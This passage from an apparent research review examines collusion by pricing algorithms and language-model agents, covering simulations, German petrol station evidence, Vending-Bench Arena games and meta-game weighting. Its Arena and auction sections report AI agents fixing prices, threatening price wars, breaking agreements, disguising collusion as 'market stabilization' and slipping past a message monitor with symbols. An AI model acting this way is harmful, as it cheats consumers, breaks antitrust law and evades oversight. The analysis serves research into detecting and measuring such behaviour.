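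The data-access experiment did not include a market with two poorly informed DeepSeek agents, but these tests suggest how such a pair might behave. Two Gemini agents without access to their rival's prices scored 0.56, while the DeepSeek pair with unequal data scored 0.23 on the same index. If the untested pair behaved like the Gemini agents, unequal data would lower prices more than a lack of data on both sides. The models and prompts differ, however, so only a test with one model could confirm this.

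### One agent against ten kinds of opponent

Bichler and colleagues also filled in most of a row of a cross-play matrix, pairing the raw-history agent with ten kinds of opponent in the market with differentiated products. Each pairing ran for 300 periods with two to six seeds. The table gives each firm's price index:

| Opponent | Seeds | Raw-history agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 3 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
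| A rule that undercuts its last price by one step | 2 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| The same model choosing odds over 21 prices | 6 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Regret matching that learns from its own profit | 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A fixed monopoly price | 3 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Exp3 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PPO | 2 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| UCB | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Tsallis-INF, a relative of Exp3 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Full-information regret matching | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

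The same agent could end near the monopoly price or at the competitive price, depending on its opponent. Small differences between rows mean little with so few seeds, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large.

Some of the middle scores probably reflect unfinished learning. The learning algorithms start by trying prices almost at random. If their price options ranged from 1.40 to 2.00, as in the other tests in this market, random pricing would score about 0.50, close to the scores of Exp3, PPO and the slower version of regret matching. Bichler and colleagues don't report how two such learners would price against each other after 300 periods, so there is no suitable baseline for measuring the effect of mixing algorithms.

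The opponent with a fixed price gives better evidence about strategy because it never reacts. Against this opponent, the raw-history agent charged about 1.67, which is almost exactly the most profitable reply. The agent can therefore find a profitable price cut when there is no risk of retaliation. Against its own copy, it passed up such cuts and kept its price high, as an agent would if it expected the rival to respond. This makes it less likely that the agent simply failed to discover undercutting, though it doesn't prove that the agent reasons about retaliation. The Q-learning agents in the partner-swap experiments gave much weaker evidence of a strategy.

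In the winner-takes-all market, Bichler and colleagues tested the summary agent against Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB, with ten seeds and 2,000 periods each. It earned 71 to 72 percent of total profit in all four pairings, mainly by undercutting learners that were still trying high prices. Near the end, market prices averaged between 0.14 and 0.17, above the competitive range but far below the ceiling. Tacit coordination poorly explains those prices, since one firm was taking customers from a slower one.

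Bichler and colleagues ran the raw-history agent against learners and simple rules in this market only once per opponent, so the results are illustrations:

- Against Exp3, it earned 63 percent of the profit over 300 periods.
- Against coin betting, an algorithm that works out what every price would have earned, it earned only 29 percent. The algorithm stayed a step or two below its high price for about 200 periods, until the agent gave up and both prices fell.
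- Against a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it after no sale, the agent matched the rule's price from the third period. Each tie counted as a sale, so both prices climbed to the ceiling by period 21 and stayed there.

The last of these runs reached the monopoly price even though one partner was a rule with no strategy for sustaining it. Testing a pricing agent only against sophisticated opponents could miss such pairings.

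### A high price with a rival just below it

When Bichler and colleagues mixed interfaces in the winner-takes-all market, the price was often high but the profit rarely equal. In the four pairings below, a raw-history agent that could see its rival's prices met a partner with a summarized history. Both used the profit-focused prompt and made a decision every period. Each row is a single run of 300 periods, with results from the last 100:

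| Partner of the raw-history agent | Partner sees rival's price | Market price | Partner's share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses odds over 21 prices | Yes | 0.356 | 66% |
| Chooses odds over 21 prices | No | 0.260 | 71% |
| Chooses one price | Yes | 0.279 | 86% |
| Chooses one price | No | 0.254 | 25% |

In the run with the highest price, the raw-history agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its partner charged the same in two thirds of them and one step less in the rest. Each earned 130 when they tied, but when the partner undercut, it earned 247 and the raw-history agent earned nothing. The raw-history agent never lowered its price in response, so the price stayed almost at the monopoly level while the partner collected two thirds of the profit.

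Hiding the rival's price from that partner made such precise undercutting impossible. It learned instead from its own sales that high prices still sold. The raw-history agent sometimes cut its price to win customers back, then returned to the top price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", in which one firm holds or restores a high price and a firm below it takes the sales. Average prices can stay far above cost even though the market never settles.

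The interface does not determine which firm benefits. With GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning, the agent that saw the raw history earned 96 percent of the profit against a partner that saw summaries and chose one price, but with Gemini, the partner earned 86 percent in the same pairing.

These runs can't isolate the effect of mixing agent types, because Bichler and colleagues did not test either type against its own copy in this market. The summary agents that priced competitively against their own copies are poor substitutes for those missing tests, because they made decisions less often and the 25-period version also had a different prompt.

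Two-firm results also did not predict three-firm results. One raw-history agent and one partner that chose odds had sustained high prices, but adding a second copy of either lowered the price to between 0.112 and 0.118, at or near the competitive range. Three raw-history agents averaged 0.26, and four reached the ceiling. These too were single runs, so they do not show that a fourth firm raises prices.

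### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations can't show whether firms' actual software behaves this way. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

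The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Because well-run stations might both adopt earlier and earn more, they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brands may help their stations pay for new technology, and a brand's decision should not depend on conditions at one station.

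A 2021 draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives separate figures for markets with two stations. Compared with markets where neither station adopted pricing software, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent, where both adopted it, and did not change where only one did. Unlike most of the simulations, this comparison includes both types of homogeneous market as well as the mixed one. The average change in the homogeneous markets is a 19 percent increase (the mean of 0 and 38 percent), so the mixing effect is about −19 percentage points.

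The draft also offers some evidence on why. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. The stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with their own cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This is consistent with software that slowly learned to deter undercutting. The evidence is less direct than in a simulation, because the researchers inferred adoption and could not force a price cut to observe the response.

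*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a broadly similar result from a laboratory experiment in which people chose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm that colludes in self-play. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm raised prices when adoption was voluntary. Participants undercut the algorithm's prices or repeatedly overrode its decisions, and fewer of them used it as the experiment went on.

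Keppo and colleagues suggest that the petrol station results may mean collusion requires similar algorithms. But the mixed markets in that study pair a station that uses pricing software with one that doesn't, rather than two stations using different programs. Clark and Ershov (2023), who were part of the research team, point out that nobody could observe which program each station used, so two adopters may have run the same product or products from different vendors. They recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software in petrol markets, which would make it possible to compare the two cases.

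## Arenas where language models compete and can talk

In the pricing experiments described so far, the agents could communicate only through their prices. A language model that runs a business can also email a competitor, and two such agents can explicitly agree on a minimum price.

Much of the recent evidence on agreements to collude comes from arenas, in which several models compete in one long, open-ended task. A cross-play matrix repeats each of a fixed set of pairings equally often, whereas the organizer of an arena usually picks models because they are new, runs a few games and reports the most striking behaviour.

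### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. Andon Labs is a start-up that studies how AI agents run businesses. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds wholesalers online, haggles with them by e-mail, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

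In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can e-mail one another and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in the July 2026 games the agents knew their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, because each used a human name. They could also report one another to management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

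Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The market is therefore closer to Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all game than to the logit market. Undercutting by one cent can win nearly all the sales, which makes a price agreement both valuable and tempting to break.

### Who proposed, who joined and who cheated

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude World reported that the model recruited all three of its rivals, including an older Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of the company's own report on the model, also describes price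 collusion as one result of a stronger motivation to win.

In May, Claude Opus 4.8 played against its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 on the risk that a rival might report it for collusion. The model decided that the rules allowed price coordination, accepted a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It later noted that both other parties had confirmed and that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened a price war against agents that strayed from an agreed price. On other occasions it declined to collude, apparently to avoid punishment rather than on moral grounds.

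The next three line-ups produced very different results:

| Line-up (2026) | Games | Who proposed agreements | Who joined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, but never GPT-5.5 |
| July: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | At least Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All three |
| September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | Nobody | Nobody |

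The June games come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one of them, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In two other cases, it described a plan as "technically collusion" and went ahead with it.

A pricing deal in the July games failed quickly, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Once its rivals had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the new price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

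GPT-5.6 Sol's price cut reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent and won it Opus 5's customers. The agreement had broken down, but the price was not yet competitive. After both models had cheated, it was still 43 percent above cost, so at that point buyers had gained almost nothing.

Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) one, according to both Inc. Russia and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts don't show which model was least reliable, because a model that joins more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by product, and it offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. TechRepublic adds that Opus 5 had recognized at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

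Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms the central finding that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. That count combines proposing with joining, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5 proposed the cartel. In the September games, none of the three models colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times.

### What a few games can establish

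A single recorded agreement is enough to show that a model will fix prices under some conditions, and the e-mails identify who proposed it. Without messages, researchers have to infer intent from prices or from private notes, which can mislead, as those of Lee's DeepSeek agents did. An e-mail that proposes a price floor to a rival needs less interpretation because it is itself part of the collusion.

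It is harder to tell how much the agreements raised prices. There is no formula for the competitive price in the Arena, so a collusion index can't be calculated, and an agent may charge a high price for reasons other than collusion. Opus 4.8, for example, priced a Coke well above what its competitors charged and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning".

Final balances are a poor substitute for a collusion index because they also depend on how well each agent buys its stock. The September models finished with a combined average of $26,554 without colluding. The July models, which did collude, finished with about $17,600 between them, according to TechFeed's figures. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 came from solo games, where it had no rivals to collude with.

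The small number of games also leaves the frequency of collusion uncertain. If the September line-up formed cartels in half of all games, a set of four games would include no cartels about 6 percent of the time. Andon Labs acknowledged this problem in June and ran more simulations of other businesses. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

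A model's behaviour may also depend on its rivals, a problem that more games with the same line-up would not solve. Cartels formed in all six games in July but in none of the four in September, too large a change to attribute to chance. Anthropic had replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, but both rivals had changed as well. The thirty or so rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 was less willing to collude, but the absence of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed a price floor in July, may also have contributed.

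GPT-5.5 may behave differently with different rivals. It never accepted a proposal in June. But Opus 4.8's note from May refers to two partners in its cartel, and if that game included only the three models that Andon Labs names, GPT-5.5 was one of those partners.

Counting who starts a cartel has another weakness, because a model that writes first leaves its rivals less to propose. Fable 5 sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high. It therefore sent at least about twelve times as many coordination e-mails. Opus 4.8 might have started some cartels if its rival had sent fewer e-mails.

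### Rotating the line-ups

An organizer can separate a model's own tendency from the influence of its rivals by rotating the line-ups. Four models, A to D, form four groups of three, each of which leaves out one model. Every model then plays in three line-ups and meets each possible pair of rivals once. In the invented results below, each number is how many games out of ten included a proposal by that model to fix prices:

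| *Invented numbers* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B and C** | 9 | 1 | 0 | – |
| **A, B and D** | 8 | 7 | – | 1 |
| **A, C and D** | 9 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **B, C and D** | – | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Model A proposes price fixing in almost every game, whoever its rivals are, so the tendency appears to come from A itself. Model B proposes it often when model D is present but rarely otherwise. An organizer who tested B only without D would have concluded that B was nearly harmless.

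A simple statistical model makes the comparison more precise. Let $x_{i,jk}$ be how often model $i$ proposes an agreement when its rivals are $j$ and $k$:

$$x_{i,jk} = t_i + r_j + r_k$$

Here $t_i$ is the model's own tendency, and $r_j$ is how much rival $j$'s presence raises or lowers it. The rotation gives 12 observations for eight unknowns, one of which is redundant because adding the same amount to every $r$ and subtracting twice that amount from every $t$ leaves the predictions unchanged. If the organizer sets the average $r$ to zero, each $t$ describes how a model behaves with average rivals from this pool.

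That leaves five observations to test whether the simple model fits. It would fit the invented table badly, because D greatly increases B's proposals and has almost no effect on A's or C's. If the organizer recorded only one result per line-up, such as the average price, the four observations would be enough to estimate the contributions of the four language models, but not to check whether those contributions add up.

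Even the full rotation doesn't show whether C is harmless. Each of C's three line-ups includes another model that proposes price fixing in at least eight games out of ten, so C may not have needed to propose it. A game with three copies of C would test this. Running such games for every model would also provide the homogeneous markets needed to calculate a mixing effect.

Andon Labs' line-ups from May and June happen to form half of such a rotation among Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The two remaining line-ups would put Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 in the same game, once with GPT-5.5 and once with Opus 4.8. Running them would show whether Fable 5 still starts every cartel when it faces another model with a record of price fixing.

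### Messages in a controlled auction

The effect of e-mail can't be measured in an arena that always allows it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of communication between sellers by switching a message channel on and off. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. Every round, the sellers name asking prices and the buyers name bids. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a matched pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. With the channel on, each seller can send one message per round to all the other sellers.

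The first two rows below compare ten sessions with messages and ten without. The last three rows compare models, and combine results from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet buyers:

| Sellers | Messages | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | Yes | $90.52 | $451 |
| Five GPT-4.1 | No | $87.71 | $613 |
| Five GPT-4.1 | Yes | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | $89.37 | $638 |
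| Five Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | $88.63 | $536 |

With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed higher and became more similar. Their private reasoning also showed more attempts to coordinate, according to another language model that rated it without seeing the messages. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages with and without messages overlap.

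Coordination did not raise the sellers' total profit. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot implies roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have held out for prices that the buyers refused to pay.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would allow everyone to trade, so $90 is not the only competitive price under standard theory. Differences between conditions are therefore better evidence of collusion than prices slightly above $90.

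The mixed group traded at prices about 95 cents below the weighted average of the two single-model groups and earned about $62 more. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors, so the experiment shows no clear effect of mixing models in either direction. The buyers may matter as much as the mix of sellers. Five GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages earned $451 in the first set of sessions and $603 in the second, where some of the buyers were Claude models. Part of that gap could be chance.

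All the mixed sessions allowed messages, so it remains unknown whether a message channel helps different models collude more than it helps copies of the same model. It plausibly could, because agents that can state a price floor don't need to have learned compatible responses. The swapped Q-learning agents failed to collude because they lacked such responses. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* offers some support, describing another auction with a message channel in which all the models negotiated explicit price floors and some arranged to take turns at profitable trades.

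Pressure on the sellers had a larger effect than messages or the choice of model. When Agrawal and colleagues added a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with thin margins, the average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26. Without the note, a monitor that could read and restrict the sellers' messages lowered the price to $86.24. Some sellers kept signalling with symbols such as a downward arrow after the monitor limited their messages to five characters. With both the note and the monitor, the price was $96.16, so the threat of losing a trading licence did little to restrain sellers that were also threatened with decommissioning.

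The Arena's instruction that only the final balance counts is a milder form of the same pressure. Its cartels may therefore be poor evidence of how agents would behave if their owners also told them to obey antitrust law.

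## Turning a table of pairings into one estimate

A competition authority may want a single figure for how readily pricing agents collude. A cross-play matrix can provide one only after someone decides how often each pairing occurs. In Lee's markets, which mixed language models from four providers, the average collusion index ranged from −0.15 to 0.92, and changing the mixture of pairings could produce any overall average between those values.

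### The weighted average

Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the collusion index when agent $i$ meets agent $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight on that cell. The estimate is

$$\bar\Delta = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i\sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

If competitors choose their software independently, and a share $s_i$ of them choose agent $i$, then $w_{ij} = s_i s_j$. If half of all firms used the same agent, it would meet its own copy in a quarter of markets. Each mixed pairing appears twice in the sum, once for each order, so its share of markets is $2s_is_j$.

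Ten of Lee's markets fill a matrix for four models. Each market had four firms, so a cell stands in for a pairing in which each side runs two of them:

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | **0.72** | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | 0.92 | **0.79** | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.33 | **0.24** | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | 0.35 | −0.04 | −0.11 | **−0.15** |

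The diagonal cells average 0.40 and the off-diagonal cells 0.36, so mixing models seems to lower collusion slightly. Without GPT, the averages are 0.58 and 0.66, and mixing seems to raise collusion. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but their sign depends on whether the pool includes GPT. Leaving GPT out gives its cells a weight of zero, which might be reasonable because few sellers would keep a model whose prices never settle. But GPT was also the cheapest of the four models, at a twentieth of Claude's price per input token, so some sellers might choose it.

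With independent choices, the estimate splits into a self-play part and a mixing part:

$$\bar\Delta = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta_{ii} + \sum_{i<j} 2 s_i s_j\, m_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the pairing's mixing effect. With equal shares, the self-play part is 0.40 and the mixing part is −0.03, giving an estimate of 0.37. Self-play alone is close to this only because the positive and negative mixing effects nearly cancel. If half of all firms used Claude and half used GPT, the self-play part would be 0.32, but the full estimate would be 0.14.

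If competitors tend to buy the same product, mixed pairings become rarer, so the mixing part of the formula shrinks and the estimate moves towards the self-play average.

### Equal weights, market shares, equilibrium and the worst case

The table compares four ways to weight Lee's ten cells. The market shares are invented: 50 percent for Gemini, 30 percent for Claude and 10 percent each for DeepSeek and GPT.

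| Weights | Collusion index | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Invented market shares | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Equilibrium shares | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Worst cell (Gemini with Claude) | 0.92 | 1.03 |

Researchers usually give every entry in the pool an equal share, which is suitable when they have no information about which agents firms use. But doing so still assumes a market in which every entry is equally popular.

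Market shares are the natural weights for estimating how much collusion buyers face now. About three quarters of the rise from 0.37 to 0.65 comes from the self-play part, because the invented shares give more weight to the two models that score highest against their own copies. Nobody publishes the real shares. The census of pricing software that Clark and Ershov recommend for petrol stations would supply them for one industry. It could also record which programs compete with each other, so analysts would not have to assume that stations choose their software independently.

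Lee's experiment would need many more cells for such a calculation to describe four-firm markets properly. If four firms chose their models independently and each model had an equal share, only 25 percent of markets would have one of the eleven compositions that Lee tested. With the invented shares, the figure is 28 percent. Most of the rest would have three firms on one model, or two firms on one model and the other two each on a different model.

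Reporting the worst cell suits an authority that wants to know whether any combination is dangerous. It requires no information about market shares, but which cell is worst depends on the measure. Gemini with Claude has the highest profit-based index, but the all-GPT market has the highest average price. Buyers fared worst in the all-Gemini market, where Lee's index of consumer surplus was −0.19, on a scale where 0 is the cartel outcome and 1 is the competitive one. The highest of many noisy averages also tends to be an overestimate, and this bias grows with the number of cells. The bias matters little for Gemini with Claude, whose 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 0.96.

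### Letting firms choose

Equilibrium shares come from asking which agents firms would pick if each wanted the highest profit. The game in which firms make that choice is called a meta-game, because the firms choose software and the software then plays the pricing game. It needs each side's own profit, which Lee reports on the scale of the collusion index. Each row below gives the score of a side that uses the model on the left:

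| Own model | Against Gemini | Against Claude | Against DeepSeek | Against GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

GPT earns less than every other model in every column, so no profit-seeking firm would choose it. Once GPT is removed, DeepSeek earns less than Claude in every remaining column, so firms would not choose it either. Claude and Gemini are then best replies to each other.

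This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, one side uses Gemini and the other uses Claude, which is the worst cell, with an index of 0.92. In the second, each side chooses at random, with a 28 percent chance of Gemini and 72 percent of Claude. Both models then earn the same on average, so neither side can gain by changing its odds. The index in this second equilibrium is 0.84.

DeepSeek drops out even though it earns more than its partner in all three of its two-model markets. Against Claude, it earns 0.39 while Claude earns 0.27, but a side facing Claude could earn 0.88 by using Gemini instead. A model does better by earning slightly less than its rival in a high-profit market than by beating its rival in a low-profit one.

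The cost of a poor choice is called regret. If $u(k,\sigma^*)$ is the profit from using agent $k$ against a rival that follows the equilibrium mixture $\sigma^*$, then

$$\text{regret}(k) = u(\sigma^*,\sigma^*) - u(k,\sigma^*)$$

At the mixed equilibrium, Gemini and Claude have zero regret, DeepSeek has 0.31 and GPT has 1.02. A firm that picked GPT would therefore give up slightly more than the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

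These equilibria are only an illustration. They assume that firms switch in pairs, because Lee did not test what happens when a single firm in a homogeneous market switches.

### The meta-game of Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues designed an experiment around this question. They wanted to know whether collusion would survive if each firm chose its own trained agent and its own speed of learning, instead of receiving the same set-up as its rival. For Q-learning in the standard two-firm market, the procedure has six steps:

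1. **Train.** They trained 500 pairs with different seeds and randomly chosen learning and exploration settings, which produced 1,000 agents.
2. **Sort.** They scored each agent by its profit with its training partner and by its profit against the opponent best equipped to exploit it. "Robust colluding" agents rank in the top third on both scores. "Colluding" agents do well with their partner but are easy to exploit. "Less colluding" agents do poorly with their partner but are harder to exploit.
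3. **Add a learning rate.** An agent in each group could keep learning quickly, slowly or hardly at all. With a randomly initialized agent as a tenth option, this gave firms ten types of agent to choose from.
4. **Sample.** They drew one agent of each type, and redrew if two agents were identical or had trained together.
5. **Fill the payoff matrix.** Every type played every other for 10,000 periods. They repeated the draw 40 times with 100 starting points each, so each cell averages 4,000 runs.
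6. **Solve.** They looked for equilibria and calculated each type's regret, along with its average profit against all ten types equally weighted.

At Amazon's rate of one price update every 15 minutes, 10,000 periods last a little over three months. Frozen Q-learning agents' profits had fallen to roughly competitive levels when they met new partners. The learning rate determines how much of that lost coordination a pair can rebuild in the time available.

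When both firms had costs of 1.0, Luo and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both use a colluding agent that learns quickly, and the collusion index is about 70 percent. In a second equilibrium, firms choose that type about half the time and robust colluding agents the other half, and the index is around 50 percent. In both equilibria, neither firm could earn more by switching to another of the ten types. So in this market, agents that have never interacted can collude without the firms coordinating on their software.

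The figures of 70 and 50 percent can't be compared directly with an equal-weights average from the payoff matrix. They describe the end of the contest, whereas the payoffs probably average over all of it, including the early periods when the agents were still adapting. By the payoff matrix, each firm earns 0.28 in the first equilibrium, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly, which gives an index of about 50 percent. The index is about 36 percent in the second equilibrium, and equal weights on all ten types also give 36 percent. On this measure, rational choice raises the estimate in the first equilibrium and leaves it unchanged in the second.

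### When the equilibrium moves

Even modest changes in the market led firms to choose different agents. When Luo and colleagues lowered both costs to 0.8, the possible gains from collusion rose but collusion fell. They attribute this to a stronger temptation to undercut, which pushes firms towards agents that are hard to exploit. Shortening the contest to 3,000 periods had a similar effect. The equilibrium then put 83 percent of its weight on robust colluding agents that hardly learn, because a firm has less time to recover from a bad start.

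Unequal costs had the clearest effect. With costs of 1.0 and 0.8, the low-cost firm always chose a less colluding agent, and its rival mostly chose a robust one. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists. But in their payoff matrix, the high-cost firm still earned about 0.19 in the most common pairing, compared with 0.17 under competition, and the low-cost firm earned 0.36, compared with 0.31. Unequal costs therefore weakened collusion but left some of the extra profit. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 76 percent when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but their agents used the same settings and had trained together.

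The result depends as much on the list of options as on the market. In a further test, Luo and colleagues offered only colluding and robust colluding agents, with learning rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Colluding agents dropped out of the equilibrium, which mixed robust colluding agents with rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and produced an index of about 40 percent. They see this as a sign that collusion is robust to the learning rate. Some collusion did remain, but the equilibrium with an index of 70 percent disappeared.

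A similar change occurred with UCB, the algorithm that favours prices it has seldom tried. When firms could choose only among UCB agents, the trained agents colluded more than Q-learning agents did. Luo and colleagues then added one randomly initialized Q-learning agent to the pool. It had been a poor choice in the Q-learning game, where most trained agents exploited it, but in the UCB game it received 48 percent of the equilibrium weight. UCB agents collude readily but are also easy to exploit, which the game with only UCB agents had not revealed.

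An agent's average score against all opponents can also be a poor guide to whether a firm should choose it. In another version of the Q-learning game, some agents started with pessimistic estimates of future profit. The type with the highest average score was a fast-learning colluding agent with optimistic estimates. But its regret was 0.010, or about 9 percent of the gain from perfect collusion, because the robust agents that firms would choose could exploit it.

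### Six versions of one language model

The same procedure gave a much larger effect for language models. Luo and colleagues built six strategies from GPT-5-mini by varying the prompt's record of earlier play against a particular opponent and its strategic advice. Firms could charge only four prices, and each contest lasted 50 periods.

| Earlier play in the prompt | Advice in the prompt | Equilibrium weight | Average score against all six |
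|---|---|---|---|
| Against Tit for Tat | Predict the rival and respond to it | 44% | 37% |
| Against a robust Q-learning agent | None | 56% | 26% |
| Against a robust Q-learning agent | Expect a rival that learns to exploit you | 0% | 15% |
| Against a copy of itself | Predict the rival and respond to it | 0% | 15% |
| Against a copy of itself | Expect a rival that learns to exploit you | 0% | 11% |
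| None | None | 0% | 11% |

The same payoff matrix gives a collusion index of about 19 percent with equal weights and about 70 percent with equilibrium weights. Four of the six strategies price close to the competitive level against one another, which pulls down the equal-weights average. But a firm that wants profit would choose one of the other two, which collude with each other.

The strategy with a Tit for Tat history could also restore high prices after a long spell of competition, but only against some opponents. It did this by repeatedly offering a high price until its rival followed. The other equilibrium strategy returned to competitive prices as soon as its rival defected.

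The 70 percent depends on two strategies that the experimenters built. Both had a record of play against a cooperative but unexploitable opponent, and a seller who simply installed the model would have no such record. The strategy in the last row of the table is closest to ordinary use, and it charged the competitive price unless the market started at a high one. When the two equilibrium strategies are excluded, no pairing earned more than 0.24 per firm, about 15 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. The experiment therefore shows that firms would have a reason to adopt such prompts if they knew about them, but not how many firms would discover them.

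### Would firms choose this way?

An equilibrium estimate assumes that firms know how every available agent performs against every other, choose only for profit, and keep adjusting until none can do better. Luo and colleagues also assume that each firm knows its rival's costs. A seller who picks a pricing tool because it works with the shop's existing software meets none of these conditions. The tools' market shares would give a better forecast for such sellers.

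Equilibrium weights are more useful for testing whether collusion would last. High prices may fade without intervention if they appear only when firms use agents that a profit-seeking firm would soon replace. But if the agents in the high-price cells are each firm's best choice, competition between software vendors would not remove those agents.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, reached a more reassuring answer from a much larger meta-game. Two designers each set three parameters of a Q-learning agent: its learning rate, how often it explores and how much it values future profit. Ten values for each parameter gave 1,000 agents and a million pairings. Carissimo and colleagues simulated every pairing 40 times, which took a week on many processors in parallel and would have taken more than 12 years on one.

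The agents choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, production costs nothing, and demand equals 6 minus the lowest price. If both firms charge 3, the monopoly price, each earns 4.5, but a firm that cuts to 2 while the other stays at 3 earns 8.

This meta-game has a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose the same settings. The agents price at random 28 percent of the time and have a discount factor of 0.22, so they care little about the future. Prices are erratic and only slightly above the competitive level, partly because agents with such a low discount factor would always prefer to undercut. In this game, a firm facing a grim trigger rival that punishes with a price of 1 needs a discount factor of at least 0.64 for the monopoly price to be worth keeping.

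Carissimo and colleagues conclude that sustained high prices require designers to set their parameters jointly, which they call "algorithm orchestration" and regard as explicit collusion. Luo and colleagues found that firms could end up with collusive agents while choosing them independently. The results probably differ mainly because the two groups treated learning differently. Carissimo and colleagues started their agents from scratch and averaged profit over all 40,000 periods, so the average included any profit lost while the agents experimented. Luo and colleagues ignored training costs and measured profit only after firms had installed their agents.

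Carissimo and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by scoring agents only on what they had learned by the end. The equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99, and the exploration rate rose from 28 to 44 percent. Designers therefore prefer patient agents that explore a lot when results during learning don't count. Whether real firms lose money while their agents learn depends on whether they can train them in simulation.

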